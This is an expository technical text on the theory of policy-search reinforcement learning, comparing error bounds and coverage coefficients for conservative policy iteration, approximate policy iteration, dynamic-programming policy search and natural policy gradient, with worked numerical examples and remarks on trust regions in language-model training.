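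Scherrer and Geist left open whether both factors are necessary for this kind of policy search. They showed that one of them would disappear if the final policy's advantages were small when averaged over μ itself, but they did not know of an efficient way to find such a policy.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality could replace the worst-case ratio here with C₂, the second-moment ratio of d* to d^π_μ. Since g is at most R, its mean square is at most R times its mean, so the bound becomes √(C₂Rε)/(1−γ). This bound can be finite when the worst-case ratio is infinite, but it shrinks only in proportion to √ε. On the machine, it is 4.2 instead of 0.99.

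### Two kinds of shift

The proof that each update helps and the proof of the final guarantee deal with different changes of distribution. The update moves the learner from its old policy to its new one, and a small α keeps the states the two policies visit similar. The final guarantee compares the learner with the comparator, and α does not affect the density ratio in that guarantee. For example, if every episode starts at i, the machine's learner has an OPT of 0, so the algorithm would stop at once without having made a harmful update.

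Later methods also take small steps, but they limit how far the action probabilities may move instead of mixing policies. The permitted range is called a trust region. The change is usually measured by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard penalty as 2γξD²/(1−γ)², where ξ is the largest advantage in absolute value and D is the largest total variation in any state. Kakade and Langford's penalty has the same form for small α, because mixing keeps D at or below α.

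In language-model training, each token (a word or part of a word) is an action, and there is usually no discounting, so 1/(1−γ) is infinite. For answers of T tokens, Qi and colleagues derive a penalty of 2ξT(T−1)D², where ξ is now the largest reward, so the penalty grows roughly with the square of T. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) consider answers of 4,096 tokens, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence (another measure of change) of at most 0.0001 per token. The classical penalty is then 1,677, although no reward exceeds 1. Li, Liu and colleagues derive bounds that grow more slowly with T. If the old and new policies differ little over whole answers, these bounds reduce the penalty to 8.2, or to 4.1 with separate limits on total variation. Both figures still exceed the maximum reward.

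These penalties depend on the worst state, whereas practical algorithms usually limit an average over sampled states. Sanokowski, Sarmadi and Khadiv (2026) acknowledge in *FERPO* that limiting this average does not guarantee the worst-state bound. The policy can change completely in a rare state and hardly affect the average. Qi and colleagues offer a second penalty that uses an average, 4ξ times the expected total variation summed over an answer. However, the estimated gain never exceeds 2ξ times the same sum, so this penalty can limit the damage from an update but can't guarantee an improvement.

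They also criticize the most common safeguard, which clips the ratio of a sampled token's new probability to its old one. Raising a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 gives a ratio of 100 and triggers clipping, though little probability has moved. Lowering another token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 moves nearly a fifth of the total probability, but the ratio is 0.81, which a typical lower limit of 0.8 allows. In their experiments, training was more stable when they limited an estimate of the total change instead. None of this work brings the learner's states closer to those of an optimal policy.

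### The chain

On Kakade and Langford's chain, where two of the three actions lead away from the goal, the large ratio reflects a real difficulty. Number the states from 1 to n, with the goal at n, and let a move left from state 1 have no effect. A learner that picks actions at random needs three steps on average to get from state 1 to state 2. From any later state it also makes three attempts on average to move right, but two of them go left, and each time it has to work its way back. So if h_k is the expected number of steps from state k to the next,

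h_k = 3 + 2h_{k−1},

which gives 3, 9, 21, 45 and so on. The sum over the n−1 moves is 3(2ⁿ − n − 1). For n = 50 this is 3.4 × 10¹⁵ steps.

The density ratio is just as extreme. Suppose γ is 0.99, every episode starts at state 1, and the goal gives a reward of 1 for each step in which the learner chooses right there. The comparator spends 0.99⁴⁹ ≈ 0.61 of its discounted time at the goal. In the long run, the random learner spends half as much time in each state as in the one to its left, so its share of time at the goal is at most about 2⁻⁵⁰ and the ratio is at least 6.8 × 10¹⁴. This makes the bound useless, and the data are useless too because they almost never contain a reward.

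If μ is uniform instead, one episode in fifty starts next to the goal, where a third of first moves reach it. The learner can find out what to do there, then one state further back, and so on. The ratio of d* to μ is now 0.61/0.02, or about 31, and the ratio of d* to the learner's distribution is at most a hundred times that.

The guarantee is still much too pessimistic for planning an experiment. For a suboptimality of 0.1, its limit on calls to the chooser is about 2.7 × 10¹⁵, not far below the 3.4 × 10¹⁵ steps of the random walk. But the limit grows far more slowly with the length of the chain. With 100 states, it less than doubles, while the random walk needs about 4 × 10³⁰ steps.

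### Choosing μ without knowing the answer

The ideal μ is the comparator's own visitation distribution d*, which makes the ratio of d* to μ equal to 1. But choosing it requires knowing which states an optimal policy visits, and finding that policy is the problem to be solved. A uniform μ doesn't require this knowledge, but it helps only when there are few states, since the ratio can be as large as their number.

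Kakade and Langford propose using prior knowledge of the states an optimal policy tends to visit. This can be much weaker than knowing the right actions. On the chain, for example, it is enough to know that the goal is at the right end. They also accept that some problems remain hard, and conclude that optimal policies are easier to learn if they visit a significant fraction of the state space.

Scherrer and Geist think an expert in the application should often be able to name the relevant states. They also suggest taking the states from a controller that already works acceptably. Their version of the guarantee holds for any comparator, so this controller can serve as the comparator, which makes the ratio of its state distribution to μ equal to 1. The learner is then guaranteed to do nearly as well as the controller, and may do better. The guarantee relative to an optimal policy still depends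 on how well the controller's states cover the states that policy visits.

Restarts are easy to arrange for language models. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) points out that the state is the text so far, so training can resume from any partial answer. The chain's difficulty also arises with language models. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) describes a common training method that compares several attempts at the same problem. If they all fail, the estimated advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Starting the model partway through a correct solution raises its success rate, and a longer opening generally raises it further. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) finds that a fairly small set of correct solutions can supply enough of these openings to make hard problems trainable. The knowledge of which states a good policy visits then comes from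 problems that a person or a model has already solved.

### Good coverage with a restricted policy class

However good μ is, the chooser must also be able to represent the improvements it needs. OPT allows any action in any state, but a real chooser searches a restricted class of policies, and the best policy in that class may fall short of OPT. Scherrer and Geist add the largest such shortfall, over all learners in the class, to ε in the bound. The shortfall is zero if the class is complete, meaning that for every policy in it, the class also contains one that takes the best actions by that policy's advantages. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists both coverage and completeness as requirements in the classic analysis of policy search by dynamic programming, a related method that also uses restarts.

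Li (2026) proves in *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets* that it isn't enough for the class to contain an optimal policy. In his example, episodes last H steps, there are two actions, and the density ratio of any policy's state distribution to μ is at most 4. Each policy in the class is a fixed sequence of actions, and one of these sequences is optimal. The learner practically never sees the same observation twice, so it can only learn from the final reward. That reward carries no information about the optimal sequence unless the learner guesses about H/2 of its actions correctly in a row, which has a chance of about one in a billion when H = 60.

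Li then requires μ to cover the possible next states after every state and action, with a bounded ratio. Under this stronger condition, the number of episodes needed grows exponentially in √H instead of H, and Li proves that this rate is the best possible.

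## Greedy policy iteration and errors that pass through many policies

Approximate policy iteration, an older scheme than conservative policy iteration, switches completely to each new policy instead of moving a small part of the way towards it. In round k, the learner estimates the action values of its current policy π_k, and π_{k+1} takes the action with the highest estimated value in each state. This needs far fewer rounds, but its guarantees require the restart distribution μ to cover much more than the comparator's states.

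From here on, values are unscaled again. Rewards lie between 0 and R, so no value exceeds V_max = R/(1−γ). Let the shortfall e_{k+1}(s) be the highest action value in state s under π_k minus the action value, also under π_k, of the new policy's action. The learner draws its training states directly from μ and keeps the average shortfall over μ to at most ε.

A policy can perform very badly even when the average error is small. Add a third state, h, to the two-state machine. From i, the learner can detour to h, where it can stay or leave for j. None of these actions earns a reward. Suppose the learner already has the optimal policy, which crosses from i to j, stays there, and would leave h for j. Its values are 18 at i, 20 at j and 18 at h. Let μ be the comparator's visitation distribution, which is 0.1 at i, 0.9 at j and 0 at h.

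Making the detour once lowers the return by 18 − 0.9 × 18 = 1.8, and so does staying at h for one step. A new policy that does both has an average shortfall of only 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.18, because μ gives h no weight. But from i this policy goes to h and stays there forever, earning 0 instead of 18. In the next round h has a value of 0, so the detour looks much worse and the learner may return to the optimal policy. It can then make the same mistake again, so every second policy may earn nothing even though μ matches the comparator perfectly.

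The performance difference lemma uses the advantages of the policy being judged, and conservative policy iteration stops only when those are small. Greedy policy iteration gives the weaker guarantee that the new policy has a small shortfall according to the *old* policy's values, which assume that the old policy takes over after one step. In the example, the bad policy's own largest advantages average 1.8 over μ, ten times the shortfall of 0.18.

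### Following an error through the rounds

Let V_k be the value of π_k, and let U(s) be the highest action value under π_k in state s. The loss V* − V_{k+1} splits into V* − U and U − V_{k+1}. The comparator's action is one of those U chooses from, so

V*(s) − U(s) ≤ γ E[V*(s′) − V_k(s′)],

where s′ is the state that follows the comparator's action. For the other part, U(s) exceeds the action value of the new policy's choice by e_{k+1}(s), and V_k is never larger than U. Therefore

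U(s) − V_{k+1}(s) ≤ e_{k+1}(s) + γ E[U(s′) − V_{k+1}(s′)],

where s′ now follows the new policy's action. Applying this inequality again at s′, and at every later state, adds up the discounted shortfalls along the new policy's path. In the example they are 1.8 at every step, which gives 1.8/(1−0.9) = 18, the exact loss.

Repeating the argument for earlier rounds gives a bound for π_k:

suboptimality ≤ Σ_{i<k} Σ_{j≥0} γ^{i+j} E[e_{k−i}(s_{i+j})] + γ^k V_max.

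The path in each term starts from the true starting distribution, ρ, follows the comparator for i steps and then follows π_{k−i} for j steps. The bound therefore depends on the states that the learner's past policies would visit, and nobody knows these policies in advance. The usual remedy is to take the worst case over all policies. Let c(n) be the smallest number such that, for any sequence of n policies followed from ρ for one step each, the probability of being in any state s after n steps is at most c(n)·μ(s). Each term is then at most γ^{i+j} c(i+j) ε.

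At most n+1 terms have i + j = n, so the double sum is at most K₂ε/(1−γ)², where

K₂ = (1−γ)² Σ_n (n+1) γ^n c(n).

The weights in K₂ add up to 1, so it is a weighted average of the per-step constants. Scherrer (2014), in *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes*, adds a second bound. The terms from any one round add up to at most K₁ε/(1−γ), where

K₁ = (1−γ) Σ_n γ^n c(n),

and k rounds contribute k times as much. After log(V_max/ε)/(1−γ) rounds the leftover γ^k V_max is at most ε, so there is no need for more. The second bound is therefore about K₁ε log(V_max/ε)/(1−γ)².

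### From the largest error to the average error

Early guarantees for these schemes assumed a limit ε on the largest error in any state, so they contained no density ratio. Under that assumption, the eventual suboptimality is at most 2γε/(1−γ)², or 180ε when γ is 0.9. *Error Bounds for Approximate Policy Iteration* (Munos, 2003) derived bounds from mean squared errors instead. *Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration* (Munos, 2007) did the same for a related scheme.

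Approximate value iteration keeps a single estimate of the optimal values and refits it in each round to the maximum, over actions, of the reward plus the discounted old estimate at the next state. An error from round k passes through every later policy. Its effect on the final policy depends partly on a path that follows the newest greedy policy first, then the one before it, and so on back to round k+1. The proof therefore involves sequences of different policies, and c(n) has to allow for them.

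Munos first proves a bound for each state separately, in which the loss is at most a weighted average of errors at other states. He then averages over ρ and replaces the resulting distribution of states by a multiple of μ. With mean absolute errors the factor 2γ/(1−γ)² gains a coefficient K₂, and with root-mean-square errors it gains √K₂. (His K₂ has slightly different weights.)

He illustrates the gain on a chain of N states where a move in the intended direction succeeds with probability 0.9. The two end states give a reward of 1 per step and the others give none. The learner fits a straight line to the values, and both ρ and μ are uniform. A fit that minimizes the largest error still has a largest error of 1/2, however long the chain is. With γ = 0.9 the older bound is 180 × 0.5 = 90, although no policy's value can exceed 10. A fit that minimizes the mean absolute error has an average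 error of only 2/N. A policy that always moves left concentrates probability at the left end, but in n steps that probability comes from only about 0.9n neighbouring states, so c(n) is at most 1 + 0.9n. K₂ is then about 18 for any N, and the new bound is about 6,500/N. This is below 10 only when the chain has more than 650 states, but at 10,000 states it is 0.65.

A simpler coefficient from Munos's 2003 work compares μ with the probability of a single transition, and on this chain it equals N. The per-step constants are smaller because they include the starting distribution. They can equal 1 even when every move is deterministic, for example if each policy permutes the states.

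*Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration* (Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári, 2010) replaced the worst-case ratio at each step with the square root of the second-moment ratio C₂. This helps when only a little probability ends up in badly covered states.

Their own illustration is a chain where all the probability drifts to one of N states. C₂ and the worst-case ratio both equal N here, so squaring gains nothing. They say the factor multiplying the root-mean-square error falls from √N to N^{1/4}, but their theorem gives √N, and no lower power of N can be right in general. If the fit is off by 1 in that one state and exact elsewhere, its root-mean-square error over a uniform μ is 1/√N, while its average error where the learner ends up is 1.

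Two of their other findings don't depend on this example. The first is that errors in earlier rounds matter less. An error made ten rounds before the end has 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 times the weight of one made in the last round. They tested this on a chain of 100 states, with fresh samples every 20 rounds. Drawing more samples in later rounds gave more accurate values than spreading the same total evenly across rounds. The second finding is that fewer policies need to vary freely than c(n) allows. For value iteration, one unknown policy combined with the comparator is enough. They admit that their coefficients are as hard to compute as the older ones.

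Proofs for value iteration still need more than a limit on the comparator's ratio. Jamieson teaches a version of the proof for problems with a fixed number of steps. It assumes that the same limit on the ratio holds for every policy at every step. The proof uses the states that the comparator visits and those that the algorithm's final policy visits.

### An ordering of the coefficients

Two more coefficients involve only the comparator. Let c*(n) be the per-step constant when the comparator takes all n steps, and let

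K₁* = (1−γ) Σ_n γ^n c*(n).

The last one, K*, is the worst-case ratio of d* to μ and appears in the guarantee for conservative policy iteration. It compares μ with all of the comparator's discounted visits together instead of one step at a time.

Scherrer calls one coefficient better than another if it is finite whenever the other is, and can be finite when the other is infinite. From best to worst, the coefficients are K*, K₁*, K₁ and K₂. The first three satisfy K* ≤ K₁* ≤ K₁, because d* is a weighted average of the comparator's distributions at each step, and the comparator is one of the policies allowed in c(n). K₁ can be finite while K₂ is infinite. For example, if c(n) grows like 1/(n²γ^n), the terms of K₁ shrink like 1/n², which has a finite sum, while the terms of K₂ shrink like 1/n, which does not.

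A deterministic walk along the integers separates K* from K₁*. The comparator starts at 0 and moves from n to n+1 at every step. Let μ equal d*, so that μ(n) = (1−γ)γ^n and K* is 1. At step n the comparator is certain to be at n, which gives

c*(n) = 1/μ(n) = 1/((1−γ)γ^n).

Multiplied by its weight (1−γ)γ^n, each constant contributes exactly 1 to K₁*, and the sum is infinite.

Xie and Jiang make a more general point with the same kind of walk. If there is only one action, there is only one policy, and data from that policy involve no shift, so the true ratio is 1. Yet every constant c*(n) is at least 1/(1−γ), and so is any weighted average of them. When γ is 0.99, that minimum is 100. The constants overstate the ratio because μ has to spread its weight over all the steps, while each constant compares μ with the whole probability of a single step.

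Choosing μ(n) proportional to γ^{n/2} gives distant states more weight and makes K₁* finite on the walk. When γ is 0.9, K₁* is about 38 and K* is 1.95. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no other μ gives a lower K₁*. In any problem, mixing the comparator's distributions at each step with weights proportional to γ^{n/2} gives a finite K₁*. This contradicts Scherrer, who writes that a μ with finite K* always exists but that one with finite K₁* may not.

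The claim does hold for the all-policy coefficients. Scherrer's *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms* gives an example in which the starting state has infinitely many actions, each leading to a different state. If c(1) were finite, μ would have to give each of these states a probability of at least 1/c(1), and the probabilities would add up to more than 1.

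### Policy search by dynamic programming

Greedy policy iteration fails in the example with h because the new policy replaces the old one at every step. Policy search by dynamic programming avoids this by building a policy backwards from its last step. Bagnell, Kakade and colleagues introduced it in 2003 for problems with a fixed number of steps, using a separate restart distribution for each step. Scherrer extended it to discounted problems, using a single μ.

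The first round picks a policy π₁ for one step. Each later round adds a new first step, picks a policy for it, and keeps the earlier policies for the remaining steps. After k rounds, the learner follows π_k for one step, then π_{k−1}, and so on down to π₁. If the policy from one round makes the detour to h, the learner then follows the earlier policies, which leave h for j, so it loses 1.8 instead of 18.

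The proof is short. Let v_k be the expected discounted reward over these k steps, with v₀ = 0, and let e_k(s) now be the shortfall of π_k's action when the earlier policies take over after it. If the comparator's action came first, the return would be at most v_k(s) + e_k(s). Subtracting this return from V*(s) cancels the immediate reward and leaves

V*(s) − v_k(s) ≤ γ E[V*(s′) − v_{k−1}(s′)] + e_k(s),

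where s′ follows the comparator's action. Only the comparator moves, so unrolling the inequality gives

suboptimality ≤ Σ_{i<k} γ^i E[e_{k−i}(s_i)] + γ^k V_max,

where s_i is the comparator's state after i steps. Rewards are never negative, so whatever the learner does after step k cannot make this worse.

One term of the sum that defines d* cannot exceed the whole sum, so γ^i Pr(s_i = s) ≤ d*(s)/(1−γ) ≤ K*μ(s)/(1−γ). Each round therefore adds at most K*ε/(1−γ), and

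suboptimality ≤ kK*ε/(1−γ) + γ^k V_max.

With k = log(V_max/ε)/(1−γ), this bound is about K*ε log(V_max/ε)/(1−γ)². Using c*(i) for each step instead gives K₁*ε/(1−γ) plus the same remaining term. This second bound is smaller by a factor of about 1/(1−γ) when the two coefficients are similar.

The first version has a factor of k because the errors can fall on different states in each round. On the integer walk with μ = d*, the error from round k−i could lie entirely at state i, where the comparator will be when that round's policy acts. Every round then adds the full ε/(1−γ). If the errors had the same pattern in every round, their sum would be at most K*ε/(1−γ).

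The table gives Scherrer's comparison without constant factors or powers of V_max. For conservative policy iteration, ε is an average over the states the learner visits when episodes start from μ. For the other two schemes, it is an average over μ itself.

| Scheme | Bound on suboptimality | Rounds | Policies to store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate policy iteration | K₂ · ε/(1−γ)² | log(1/ε)/(1−γ) | 1 |
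| Same, second bound | K₁ · ε log(1/ε)/(1−γ)² | log(1/ε)/(1−γ) | 1 |
| Conservative policy iteration | K* · ε/(1−γ)² | 1/ε² | one per round |
| Policy search by dynamic programming | K* · ε log(1/ε)/(1−γ)² | log(1/ε)/(1−γ) | one per round |
| Same, second bound | K₁* · ε/(1−γ) | log(1/ε)/(1−γ) | one per round |

With γ = 0.9, V_max = 20 and ε = 0.01, approximate policy iteration and policy search by dynamic programming each need 77 rounds, while the limit for conservative policy iteration is about 260 million. Policy search by dynamic programming has the best coefficient and needs few rounds, but its error bound has an extra logarithmic factor.

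Policy search by dynamic programming has to store a policy for every round, and the number of rounds grows as γ approaches 1. Scherrer describes a compromise that keeps only the last m policies and loops through them. With m = 1, this is approximate policy iteration. For larger m, the bound has the same main term as policy search by dynamic programming, plus an all-policy term multiplied by γ^m. Xie and Jiang suspect that few practitioners use such schemes because of the storage required, since γ = 0.99 calls for about 100 policies.

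The comparison also assumes that every scheme can reach the same ε. Scherrer warns that this assumption may be unfair, because the schemes search different sets of policies and involve different fitting problems.

### The random-problem experiment

Scherrer tested the schemes on randomly generated problems with 50, 100 or 200 states and 2, 5 or 10 actions. Each action led to 1, 2 or 10 possible next states, so there were 27 settings. He generated 30 problems for each setting and ran every scheme 30 times on each problem, for 100 rounds at γ = 0.99. The schemes estimated values by fitting the true values, with 10 per cent noise, using one random feature for every ten states. The restart distribution was uniform.

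He left out the original conservative policy iteration. In a trial on one 100-state problem, it took several million iterations to stop. He used two faster versions instead. One searched for a good step size in each iteration, and the other always used α = 0.1.

Approximate policy iteration tended to have the largest average loss, and its results varied most. Policy search by dynamic programming had a similar average loss to the two conservative versions of policy iteration, but its results varied much less between runs and problems, so Scherrer ranks it best overall. The conservative version with a step-size search usually converged within 10 iterations and always within 20. Looping through the last 30 policies did nearly as well as storing all of them.

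The differences almost disappeared when actions had ten possible next states. Scherrer attributes this to the random transitions, which spread every policy's visits over the state space within a few steps. No sequence of policies can then concentrate much probability in one state, so all the coefficients are small. The coefficients can differ most when each action has a single outcome, because a policy can then concentrate all its probability in one state.

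This agrees with the theory, but Scherrer did not measure the coefficients, and one of his results suggests that they are only part of the explanation. He tested a version of greedy policy iteration that draws its states from μ as usual but moves only a tenth of the way to each new policy. Its bound contains K₁, like the second bound for the ordinary greedy scheme, yet it did almost as well as the conservative version with the same step size. Much of the improvement over full greedy switching may therefore come from the small steps themselves.

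## Natural policy gradient with fitted advantages

Conservative policy iteration and policy search by dynamic programming must store a policy for every round. Natural policy gradient, which Kakade proposed in 2001, also changes its policy gradually but keeps only one set of parameters. Agarwal and colleagues prove a guarantee for it that treats two kinds of error in the fitted advantages separately. The error due to limited data is multiplied by a coefficient that can be small even when the density ratio is infinite. The error that remains with unlimited data has to be small on the comparator's states.

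### A gradient step as a regression

Let each state and action have a list of features φ(s, a), and let the policy choose actions with probabilities proportional to exp(θ·φ(s, a)), where θ is the list of parameters. Theorists call this a log-linear policy. Subtracting the policy's average features in each state gives the centred features

ψ(s, a) = φ(s, a) − Σ_a′ π(a′|s) φ(s, a′),

which are also the gradient of log π(a|s) with respect to θ. The gradient of the return is

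∇V = 1/(1−γ) · E_{d^π,π}[ψ(s, a) A^π(s, a)].

A small change in one parameter can alter the action probabilities much more than the same change in another. Natural policy gradient corrects for this by multiplying ∇V by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, F = E_{d^π,π}[ψψᵀ], which measures how strongly each parameter affects the action probabilities in the states the policy visits.

Now consider a regression that fits the advantages with a linear function u·ψ(s, a), minimizing

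E_{d^π,π}[(A^π(s, a) − u·ψ(s, a))²].

Setting the derivative to zero gives Fu = E_{d^π,π}[ψA^π] = (1−γ)∇V, so u = (1−γ)F⁻¹∇V. Apart from a constant factor, the natural gradient is therefore the coefficient vector of a least-squares fit to the learner's advantages on its own states and actions. The learner can estimate it by following its policy, estimating advantages and regressing them on ψ, without computing F.

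The learner then adds ηu to θ, where η is the step size. Writing f for the fitted advantage u·ψ, the new policy is

π_new(a|s) = π(a|s) exp(ηf(s, a)) / Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. As η grows, the update approaches the full greedy switch of policy iteration.

If every state and action has its own parameter (the tabular case) and the advantages are known exactly, f equals A^π. How often the learner visits a state then has no effect on the update there. The two-state machine shows the benefit. Take Kakade's initial policy, which stays with probability 0.8 at i and 0.1 at j. With γ = 0.9 and every episode starting at i, plain gradient ascent at first raises the log-odds of staying about nine times as fast at i as at j. The natural gradient raises them almost equally. With η = 1 the learner develops as follows:

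| Updates | Chance of staying at i | Chance of staying at j | Share of time at j | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 7.0 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 9.3 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.04 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 11.0 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 17.9 |

At first the learner visits j less and less, as it did under plain gradient ascent. But it keeps learning to stay at j, and once it has learned to, crossing from i to j becomes worthwhile. After four updates its return is within 0.13 of the best possible, which is 18.

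### With exact advantages, no ratio

Agarwal and colleagues prove that this works in general. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, let m be the number of actions, and let the tabular learner start by choosing actions uniformly. After T exact updates,

suboptimality ≤ log m / ((1−γ)ηT) + 1/((1−γ)²T).

If η is at least (1−γ) log m, then 2/((1−γ)²ε) updates are enough to reach a suboptimality of ε. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, that is 2,000 updates, regardless of the number of states or the density ratio.

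The proof starts by solving the update for the advantage, which gives ηA_t = log(π_{t+1}/π_t) + log Z_t. Let KL_t(s) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence Σ_a π*(a|s) log(π*(a|s)/π_t(a|s)), which measures how far π_t is from the comparator in state s. Averaging over the comparator's states and actions, and using the performance difference lemma, gives

(1−γ)η · suboptimality_t = E_{d*}[KL_t(s) − KL_{t+1}(s)] + E_{d*}[log Z_t(s)].

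Over T updates the divergences cancel in pairs, and what remains of them is at most log m.

The log Z_t terms seem to require knowledge of the comparator's states, but every exact update improves the policy in all states at once. Since Z_t is the average of exp(ηA_t) over the learner's actions, and A_t averages to zero, log Z_t is never negative. Applying the performance difference lemma to the new policy and the old one shows that, for any starting distribution μ,

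V_{t+1}(μ) − V_t(μ) ≥ E_μ[log Z_t(s)] / η.

The proof sets μ = d*. The inequality holds for every μ, so no episode has to start from d*. The improvements then add up to at most 1/(1−γ), the largest possible value, and this limit gives the second term of the bound.

For the run in the table, which has larger rewards and an uneven initial policy, the same proof gives a bound of about 220/T. Guaranteeing the accuracy that the learner reached in four updates would therefore take about 1,700. The 1/T rate is still tight in the worst case for small constant step sizes. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (Barua and Khodadadian, 2026) constructs problems with H steps, where H corresponds to 1/(1−γ), in which exact updates with a step size of 1/H need a number of updates proportional to H²/ε.

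Convergence can be much faster when the step sizes grow. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) proves that each update then multiplies the bound on the remaining error by 1 − 1/ϑ, where ϑ is the worst-case ratio of the comparator's visits to the starting distribution. If ϑ is 9, the bound shrinks by about 11 per cent per update. The ratio affects only the speed here, but setting the step sizes requires knowing it. Johnson and colleagues had already obtained a factor of γ per update for discounted problems in 2023, without a ratio.

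None of these results allows for errors in the advantages. Before the third update on the machine, the learner spends less than 4 per cent of its time at j, so a sample of a thousand states would include about 36 visits to j. Yet the update relies on an accurate advantage there. *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (2026), which trains several cooperating agents, likewise limits its ratio-free claim to learning without approximation or estimation error. It also notes that the ratio is always finite when the learner starts with random actions and the problem includes only reachable states. But a finite ratio can still be far too large to be useful, as on the 50-state chain.

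Errors also break the argument about log Z_t, since an update based on a wrong advantage can make some states worse.

### The bound in three parts

With a fitted advantage f_t, the suboptimality is again the sum of the estimated gain, E_{d*,π*}[f_t], and the estimation error, E_{d*,π*}[A_t − f_t], each divided by 1−γ. Agarwal and colleagues bound the average of both terms over T updates. This gives their guarantee for the best of the T policies, because its suboptimality is at most the average.

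The multiplicative update takes care of the estimated gain. In any state s,

η Σ_a π*(a|s) f_t(s, a) = KL_t(s) − KL_{t+1}(s) + log Z_t(s).

The divergences cancel as before. This time the proof simply shows that log Z_t is small. Suppose that u·φ never exceeds b in absolute value. Then the values of f_t in a state lie within a range of 2b and average to zero over the learner's actions, and Hoeffding's lemma, a standard bound on such exponential averages, gives log Z_t ≤ η²b²/2. Summing over T updates and dividing by ηT gives

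average estimated gain ≤ log m/(ηT) + ηb²/2 = b√(2 log m / T)

for the best step size, η = √(2 log m/(b²T)).

In online learning, this quantity is called regret, the average shortfall from the best fixed choice in hindsight. The bound holds in each state separately and for any sequence of bounded fits, however inaccurate, so it doesn't depend on which states the learner visits. With two actions, γ = 0.9 and b = 10, this term contributes about 118/√T to the suboptimality. At this slower rate, reducing it to 0.1 takes 1.4 million updates, compared with 2,000 for exact advantages.

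For the estimation error, let f° be the best linear fit on the learner's own distribution with unlimited data. The learner's actual fit, f, differs from it because the sample is finite. Adding and subtracting f° gives

A − f = (A − f°) + (f° − f).

The transfer error is the mean squared size of the first bracket on the comparator's states and actions:

ε_transfer = E_{d*,π*}[(A − f°)²].

An average is never larger than the root mean square, so the first bracket contributes at most √ε_transfer. ε_transfer is already defined under the comparator's distribution, so the proof doesn't have to change distributions.

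The second bracket is the sampling error. Both fits are linear, so their difference is v·ψ for some list of numbers v. Let ν be a restart distribution that supplies both a starting state and a first action. The relative condition number is

κ = max over v of E_{d*,π*}[(v·ψ)²] / E_ν[(v·ψ)²],

the largest factor by which the squared size of a linear function can grow when we move it from ν to the comparator's states and actions. The learner measures errors under its own visitation distribution d^π_ν, which is at least (1−γ)ν everywhere, so the growth from there is at most κ/(1−γ).

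Let ε_stat be the amount by which the mean squared error of f exceeds that of f°. If f has a mean squared error of 0.51 and f° has 0.50, then ε_stat is 0.01. Because f° minimizes a quadratic function, the mean squared distance between the two fits is at most ε_stat. The sampling error on the comparator's states is therefore at most √(κε_stat/(1−γ)). Putting the parts together,

suboptimality ≤ (b/(1−γ))·√(2 log m / T) + √(κε_stat/(1−γ)³) + √ε_transfer/(1−γ).

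All three terms contain the factor 1/(1−γ) from the performance difference lemma. The middle term has an extra 1/√(1−γ) because the learner may immediately leave the states drawn from ν, as the learner on the machine left j. Comparing the comparator's distribution directly with the learner's at every update would remove this extra factor, but nobody knows the learner's distributions in advance.

### An infinite ratio with κ = 2

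Suppose the learner visits two states equally often, and the comparator visits only a third state. Ignoring actions, let the features be (1, 0) and (0, 1) for the learner's states and (1, 1)/√2 for the comparator's. The learner never visits the third state, so the density ratio there is infinite, and so is C₂.

For a linear function with weights v₁ and v₂, the mean square is (v₁² + v₂²)/2 on the learner's states and (v₁ + v₂)²/2 on the comparator's. Their ratio is

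(v₁ + v₂)² / (v₁² + v₂²),

which is largest when v₁ = v₂. So κ is 2. An error of 0.1 in both of the learner's states becomes an error of 0.2/√2 ≈ 0.14 in the third. Errors of +0.1 and −0.1 cancel there. If the errors in the two visited states come from independent noise of the same size, the typical error in the third state is no larger than in the other two.

The example depends on the linear model holding in the state that the learner never visits. If the true values in the two visited states are 3 and 5, the fit predicts 8/√2 ≈ 5.66 in the third. If the true value there is 7, the transfer error is (7 − 5.66)² ≈ 1.8, but the learner can't detect it from its data because the fit is exact in the states it visits. With γ = 0.9, this error adds about 13 to the bound, which is more than the return of any policy when rewards are at most 1.

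κ never exceeds the worst-case ratio of the comparator's distribution to ν. In the tabular case with one uncentred feature for each state and action, the two are equal, because an error can then lie entirely in the worst-covered place. So κ is an improvement only when features generalize from some states to others.

With d uncentred features, a suitable ν always makes κ at most d. Agarwal and colleagues construct one by taking the smallest ellipsoid that contains all the feature vectors and putting ν on at most d² of the feature vectors on its surface. If Σ_ν is the matrix of average feature products under ν, every feature vector then satisfies φᵀΣ_ν⁻¹φ ≤ d. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (v·φ)² is at most d times its average under ν, whichever states and actions the comparator visits. Constructing ν requires knowing the features but not the rewards, the transitions or the comparator.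 This is a much weaker requirement than the knowledge of good states that conservative policy iteration needs, although the learner must still be able to start episodes at the chosen points.

For a neural network, the gradient of log π replaces the centred features and changes with every update, so κ has to stay small throughout training. *Neural Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) assumes that its concentrability coefficients, which compare distributions directly, stay below a single constant at every iteration.

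### From transfer error back to the density ratio

Transfer error is hard to measure without access to the comparator's states. The usual approximation error,

ε_approx = E_{d^π_ν}[(A − f°)²],

is easier to estimate, since it uses the learner's states and actions. Agarwal and colleagues connect the two with a step they call "crude":

ε_transfer ≤ max(d*/d^π_ν) · ε_approx ≤ max(d*/ν) · ε_approx/(1−γ).

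Here d* and ν are distributions over states and actions. The second-moment ratio C₂ cannot replace the maximum, because the step has to bound a squared error. The last term of the three-part bound becomes

√(max(d*/ν) · ε_approx/(1−γ)³).

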